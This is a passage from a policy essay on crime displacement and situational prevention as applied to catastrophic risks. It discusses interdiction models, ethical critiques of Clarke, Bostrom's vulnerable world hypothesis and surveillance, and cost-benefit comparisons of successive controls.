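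Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. But by 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could count only 217 fixes after seven months.

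That count must have missed many fixes, because Mozilla alone had reported fixing 271 flaws in its Firefox browser by May. Defenders still probably used much less of the head start than they could have. In late October there was a wave of critical flaw announcements. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency responders were strained, although he thought their efforts showed the system working. The delay would probably have achieved more if more people had been ready to make repairs when it began.

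### Rules for limiting displacement

The first rule is to control what all the routes share. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a government that wants a nuclear weapon as soon as possible and an opponent that can delay a few steps of the project. The government can see which steps the opponent has delayed and switch between three technologies for making the material. Without interference, the project takes 260 weeks. Two well-chosen delays extend it to 348 weeks, even though the government adapts as well as it can. Every delay plan the model selected included a step common to all three technologies.

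Brown and colleagues also found that secrecy made little difference. The project took 356 weeks if the government never noticed the interference, only eight weeks longer than if it did. Choosing the right steps to delay mattered much more. When the government had a limited budget, the first delay added 56 weeks and the second added 34, but the best plan the program found for three delays was only about two weeks better than for two. The model is of an imaginary country, and the interference delayed the project by less than two years rather than ending it.

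Some technologies require no scarce input. Nuclear weapons do require one, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Restricting materials would be hopeless where everything an attacker needs is already common, as with the glass, metal and batteries in one of Bostrom's thought experiments.

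Officials should also cover substitutes before they close the main route, or at the same time. American regulators took seventeen years to do this for one of the chemicals used to process cocaine. Officials can reasonably wait to see what producers switch to when the harm is reversible, but when it is irreversible, they have to ask beforehand what a capable person would do after losing the main route. If they can't cover the obvious alternatives, closing the main route may do little against the people who worry them most.

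Closing a route may even make things worse if the authorities were watching it. Suppose ten people try a route on which the police catch 70% of them, so three get through on average. The police close it, and half the people give up, but the other half move to a route on which the police catch only 10%. An average of 4.5 now get through. It can be safer to leave a route open and watch it, as DNA suppliers do when they report suspicious orders, until the authorities can also watch the alternatives. But someone has to make sure that attempts on the watched route cannot succeed, because missing one could be enough to cause irreversible harm.

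The last rule is to expect adaptation. Methamphetamine producers sometimes adapted within months, and car thieves within about ten years. Officials can set a date to review each control, look for early signs of a workaround, and prepare the next measure before the current one fails. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* compares fixed plans for delaying a weapons project with plans that change as new information arrives. A flexible plan should do at least as well in such a model, because its user can still follow the fixed one. In practice, changing the rules often has drawbacks, as American chip controls have shown.

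### Can findings about ordinary crime be carried over?

Guerette and Bowers's 26% can't go into any of the formulas above because it is a share of observations, not the share of offenders who switched. Even if researchers knew the share of burglars who switch, they would have no reason to expect the same share among people who want to start a pandemic.

Larger studies of burglars would not solve this. Criminologists would rightly consider it a great success if none of 300 blocked offenders switched, but a study of that size would have a 5% chance of finding none even if 1% of offenders were inclined to switch. Among 200 would-be defectors, 1% is two people. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding by another route, the chance of at least one success would be almost 10%. Studies of ordinary crime are good at measuring what most people do, but the risk of an irreversible act may depend on one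 or two exceptional people.

Some evidence suggests that averages across all offenders overstate how well a control works against the most capable ones. Immobilisers seem to have stopped fewer professional thieves than joyriders, and airport screening may have deterred terrorists less than other hijackers.

The reasons displacement is usually only partial apply to irreversible attacks better than the measured rates do. Someone planning such an attack, like any terrorist, may lack the skills or materials to switch to another method if the first is blocked. Some features of these attacks make displacement less likely than in burglary. A burglar can choose among thousands of houses, but there may be only a few ways to cause a global catastrophe, most of them difficult. Governments can also spend far more on watching each method than a town can spend on protecting each house.

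Another advantage of situational prevention against ordinary crime is that shopkeepers and car makers can try a measure, see how offenders get around it, and improve it. After attackers set fire to New York's subway booths, the transit authorities knew what to prevent next. With an irreversible act, officials would have to learn instead from failed attempts, accidents and tests in which investigators pose as attackers. Those can reveal a weak control, but stopping the investigators many times in a row would not show that the control would stop a more skilled attacker.

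## How much restriction would closing the alternate routes require?

The amount of restriction depends on what the remaining routes have in common. If they all need a scarce material or machine, governments can control it and leave most people alone. If they need only ordinary goods and some knowledge, governments would have to control people instead, and reliably stopping every offender could mean watching almost everyone. Critics of situational prevention have long argued that even ordinary gates, guards and cameras put too much of the burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

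### The ethical criticism

For decades people argued mostly about whether situational prevention worked. *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (von Hirsch, Garland and Wakefield, 2000) contains essays that also cover whether it was right, including whether it restricted people's movements too much or pried into their everyday lives. Von Hirsch and Shearing, two of the contributors, thought that excluding people from public places could fail to respect them as agents, who can choose to behave well. Duff and Marshall worried that many measures show distrust, and therefore disrespect, towards other citizens.

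Much of the later criticism also concerns exclusion. *Curtailing Youth* objects that planners treat crime as a technical problem and redesign public space in ways that keep certain groups out, while wealthier people buy security in gated suburbs. Some cities put dividers on benches to stop people sleeping on them, an example of what critics call hostile design. *Penalising Presence in Public Space* (Johnstone, 2017) examined British powers to remove "difficult" people from public places and concluded that the powers' marginalising effects outweighed any good intentions.

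Restrictions also burden people whom nobody suspects. Clarke describes a New York subway station where floor-to-ceiling turnstiles reduced fare evasion but made the place feel like a prison. On one housing scheme, elderly residents struggled with heavy doors and electronic keys, and their neighbours could no longer keep a friendly eye on them.

Other critics think the approach neglects why people offend. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) reports that early opponents accused the Home Office researchers of denying the "root causes" of crime, such as childhood deprivation and inequality. A bench divider may move a homeless person along without giving them anywhere to live.

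### How Clarke and Felson reply

In *Seven Misconceptions of Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (2005) answers these criticisms along with the displacement objection. One of his main arguments is that situational prevention treats everyone as open to temptation. He admits this can look cynical but considers it more defensible than blaming crime on a small group of bad people, which makes it easier to find scapegoats and justify harsh punishment. An immobiliser stops anyone without the key, whatever their age or criminal record, and non-toxic gas protected people without anyone having to identify those at risk.

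Safeguards like these can also reduce the need for punishment by preventing car thefts that could have sent people to prison. Marcus Felson and Clarke argue that very tempting opportunities create new offenders. If so, removing the opportunities keeps some people from committing a first crime. This argument is also their best answer to the complaint that situational prevention ignores the root causes of crime, because if they are right, opportunity is one of the causes. Clarke acknowledges that the evidence for several of his claims about opportunity needs strengthening. Even if he is right, a government could use cheap locks as an excuse to neglect poverty.

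Felson and Clarke also deny that advising people to take precautions blames the victim. Someone who remembers to lock a car still has every right to expect others not to steal it, and the thief is just as guilty if the owner forgets.

On inequality, Clarke points out that many protective measures are not reserved for the rich. Residents of a low-income neighbourhood in Dayton, Ohio, used gates to divide it into smaller areas, and both traffic and crime fell substantially. He also cites research on LoJack, a transmitter hidden in a car that helps police find it after a theft. Not everyone could afford one, but car theft fell more generally because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The Mexican tracking scheme, by contrast, covered a known model, and thieves stole that model in neighbouring states instead. Private security may therefore help or harm the neighbours depending on whether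 offenders can tell who has it. Gates are easy to see. *Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention* (Petersen, 2025) has a chapter on gated communities, displacement and unequal protection.

Clarke's reply about freedom is weaker. He uses Disney World as an example of tight but unobtrusive control, where barriers and cheerful staff steer visitors. Visitors accept this because it makes the day safer and more pleasant, and if they stopped accepting it, Disney World would go broke. But nobody could opt out of a similar system that covered a whole country the way a visitor who dislikes Disney World can stay at home. Clarke relies on voters in a democracy to resist such a system, which is reasonable as long as the system doesn't make resistance harder.

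He adds that when people find one measure objectionable, officials can often choose another. New Jersey banned speed cameras, which were common in Australia. But it adopted a thumbprint scheme to prevent cheque fraud, although Western Australia had rejected a similar one. A shop has many ways to discourage fraud, but officials trying to close the last route to a catastrophe may have only one measure available, and it may be the one people object to most.

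### Controlling things and controlling persons

The argument that safeguards treat everyone alike applies much better to controls on things than to controls on persons. Controls on things restrict a material, machine or place for anyone who wants to use it. Controls on persons, such as banning orders, background checks, surveillance and detention, single people out because of who they are or what officials think they might do. Some measures combine the two, as when a DNA supplier checks both the sequence and the customer.

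Different kinds of displacement push officials towards different controls:

| Displacement | What officials might do next | What they would mainly control |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Persuade other cities or countries to adopt the same rule | Things |
| Temporal | Keep the measure in place permanently | Things for a lock, persons for a patrol |
| Target | Protect other likely targets | Things |
| Tactical | Restrict the tools and materials for other methods | Things, unless the other methods need only common ones |
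| Crime type | Follow offenders from one crime to another | Persons |
| Offender | Vet or watch anyone who might take over | Persons |

Countering spatial or target displacement mostly requires more of the same control, which can be expensive but doesn't much change the relationship between officials and the public. Countering offender displacement changes it more. At the port of Rotterdam, another fence would have been little use against the employees whom traffickers had recruited, so the obvious response was to check and watch employees.

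Efforts to prevent tactical displacement can start by restricting objects and end up restricting people. The proposed cap on AI training, for example, starts with limits on chips but also restricts what researchers may study.

Biology laboratories already use both kinds of control. Bostrom (2019) notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that American institutions handling dangerous pathogens must assess the employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those employees too. These controls became more important after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Bostrom points out that someone who fails the checks can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the system concentrates on samples although information is becoming the greater concern. It would take an international agreement to close the gap between countries. Controlling information could mean checking many more people, because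 someone with the right information may not need a job in a restricted laboratory.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make such destruction extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

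In one of his scenarios, a semi-skilled team of five could make a biological agent within a year, and a single release would kill billions. He thinks that if this were possible, civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions. If the same work produced only one small nuclear device, civilisation might not be threatened, because most cities could well escape.

Bostrom finds most responses inadequate for the worst cases. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship can't prevent someone from rediscovering a dangerous idea. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere. Punishment wouldn't deter what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught.

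The remaining option is to detect preparations and intervene in time. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. He calls it the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

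Every country would have to take part in the surveillance, since an attacker could otherwise prepare in one that didn't. Bostrom argues that if one release could kill billions, a government that refused because it valued privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state can shelter pirates. Closing the last spatial route would therefore require a way to compel governments as well as individuals.

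This is far from situational prevention as Clarke defines it. He says nobody can apply situational measures wholesale, whereas the Panopticon would cover every activity in every setting. Someone can therefore support Clarke's whole programme without accepting any of Bostrom's scenario.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He says the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against doing so are stronger. He suggests starting with partial measures in the most dangerous fields, such as tracking key biological equipment, checking customers, and vetting staff in certain laboratories.

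### Errors, abuse and lock-in

Even a very accurate surveillance system would make many mistakes, because almost everyone it watched would be innocent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Suppose all 8,000 begin preparing an attack, and the system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would miss 80 plotters and flag about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every real plotter.

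Officers could clear most innocent people with a few questions, but they would have to do so without clearing any plotters. To bring the expected number of missed plotters below one, the whole process would have to miss fewer than one plotter in 8,000. A more sensitive system would miss fewer plotters, but it would usually flag more innocent people.

A government without such a system might detain people on weaker evidence. Bostrom discusses locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. He thinks the public might support something like this after losing a few cities. A milder version would only bar these suspects from the necessary equipment, which would harm them far less if the suspicion were wrong, but it works only while the equipment is scarce.

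Abuse would be harder to correct than error. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew that everything was recorded might also stop saying anything unpopular. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off until a threat appeared, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government would only have to switch it on. Waiting to build the system is also dangerous, because building it would take years and a new threat might allow only days.

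Bostrom suggests designing the system to operate only with permission from several independent bodies and to give each official only the information they need. This would make it harder for one official to abuse the system, but it would offer less protection if one party controlled all the bodies. He accepts that the design might not work in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis, but this depends on careful people staying in charge of it.

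Lock-in is the greatest danger, because bad rulers might become impossible to remove. Today people can sometimes flee a dictatorship, and other countries can show a better way to live. A world government with universal surveillance could end both. Bostrom himself calls such a government a single point of failure. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

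Surveillance of citizens also does little to restrain the governments that conduct it. Some of Bostrom's other scenarios involve states with strong incentives to attack first, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could make those scenarios more dangerous. He notes that modern states fought the bloodiest wars partly by using their control over their people to tax and conscript them.

### When is one more closed route not worth it?

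A measure can prevent crime and still be wrong. Petersen says this could be because it harms more people than it benefits or because it violates the right to free movement. Policymakers should therefore compare the burden of closing a route with the harm still prevented after some people switch to another route.

Suppose the yearly risk of an irreversible catastrophe is 0.1%, and officials are considering three further controls, each added to the ones before:

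| Control | People directly affected | Yearly risk afterwards | Extra reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register dangerous equipment | Owners of 5,000 machines | 0.06% | 0.04 points |
| Vet everyone who uses it | 100,000 workers | 0.045% | 0.015 points |
| Monitor everybody | 8 billion people | 0.035% | 0.01 points |

If the catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of damage, registration would prevent an average of $40 billion of harm a year, vetting another $15 billion, and universal monitoring another $10 billion. Registration and vetting could easily be worth their cost. Monitoring would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, more than a hundred times its benefit, without counting the loss of privacy.

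If all future generations count, $100 trillion may far understate the cost of the end of civilisation. But a higher figure wouldn't settle the matter, because permanent tyranny would harm those generations too. If the two outcomes are equally bad, monitoring increases the total risk whenever it adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of permanent tyranny, and nobody could rule out an increase that small.

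The answer would change if the danger were much greater. If an easily made weapon created a 10% yearly risk and monitoring cut it to 1%, even a large risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. The case for controlling everyone therefore depends on evidence that such a weapon is possible, that narrower controls would fail, and that monitoring would stop the people who evade those controls.

Before closing another route, officials can ask who would still use it, where those people would go next, and whether controlling things would work nearly as well as controlling people. They can also give the new rule an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone shows that it is working. This is useful for a register of laboratory equipment but much less reassuring for a surveillance system, because its operators could watch everyone who wanted it to end.
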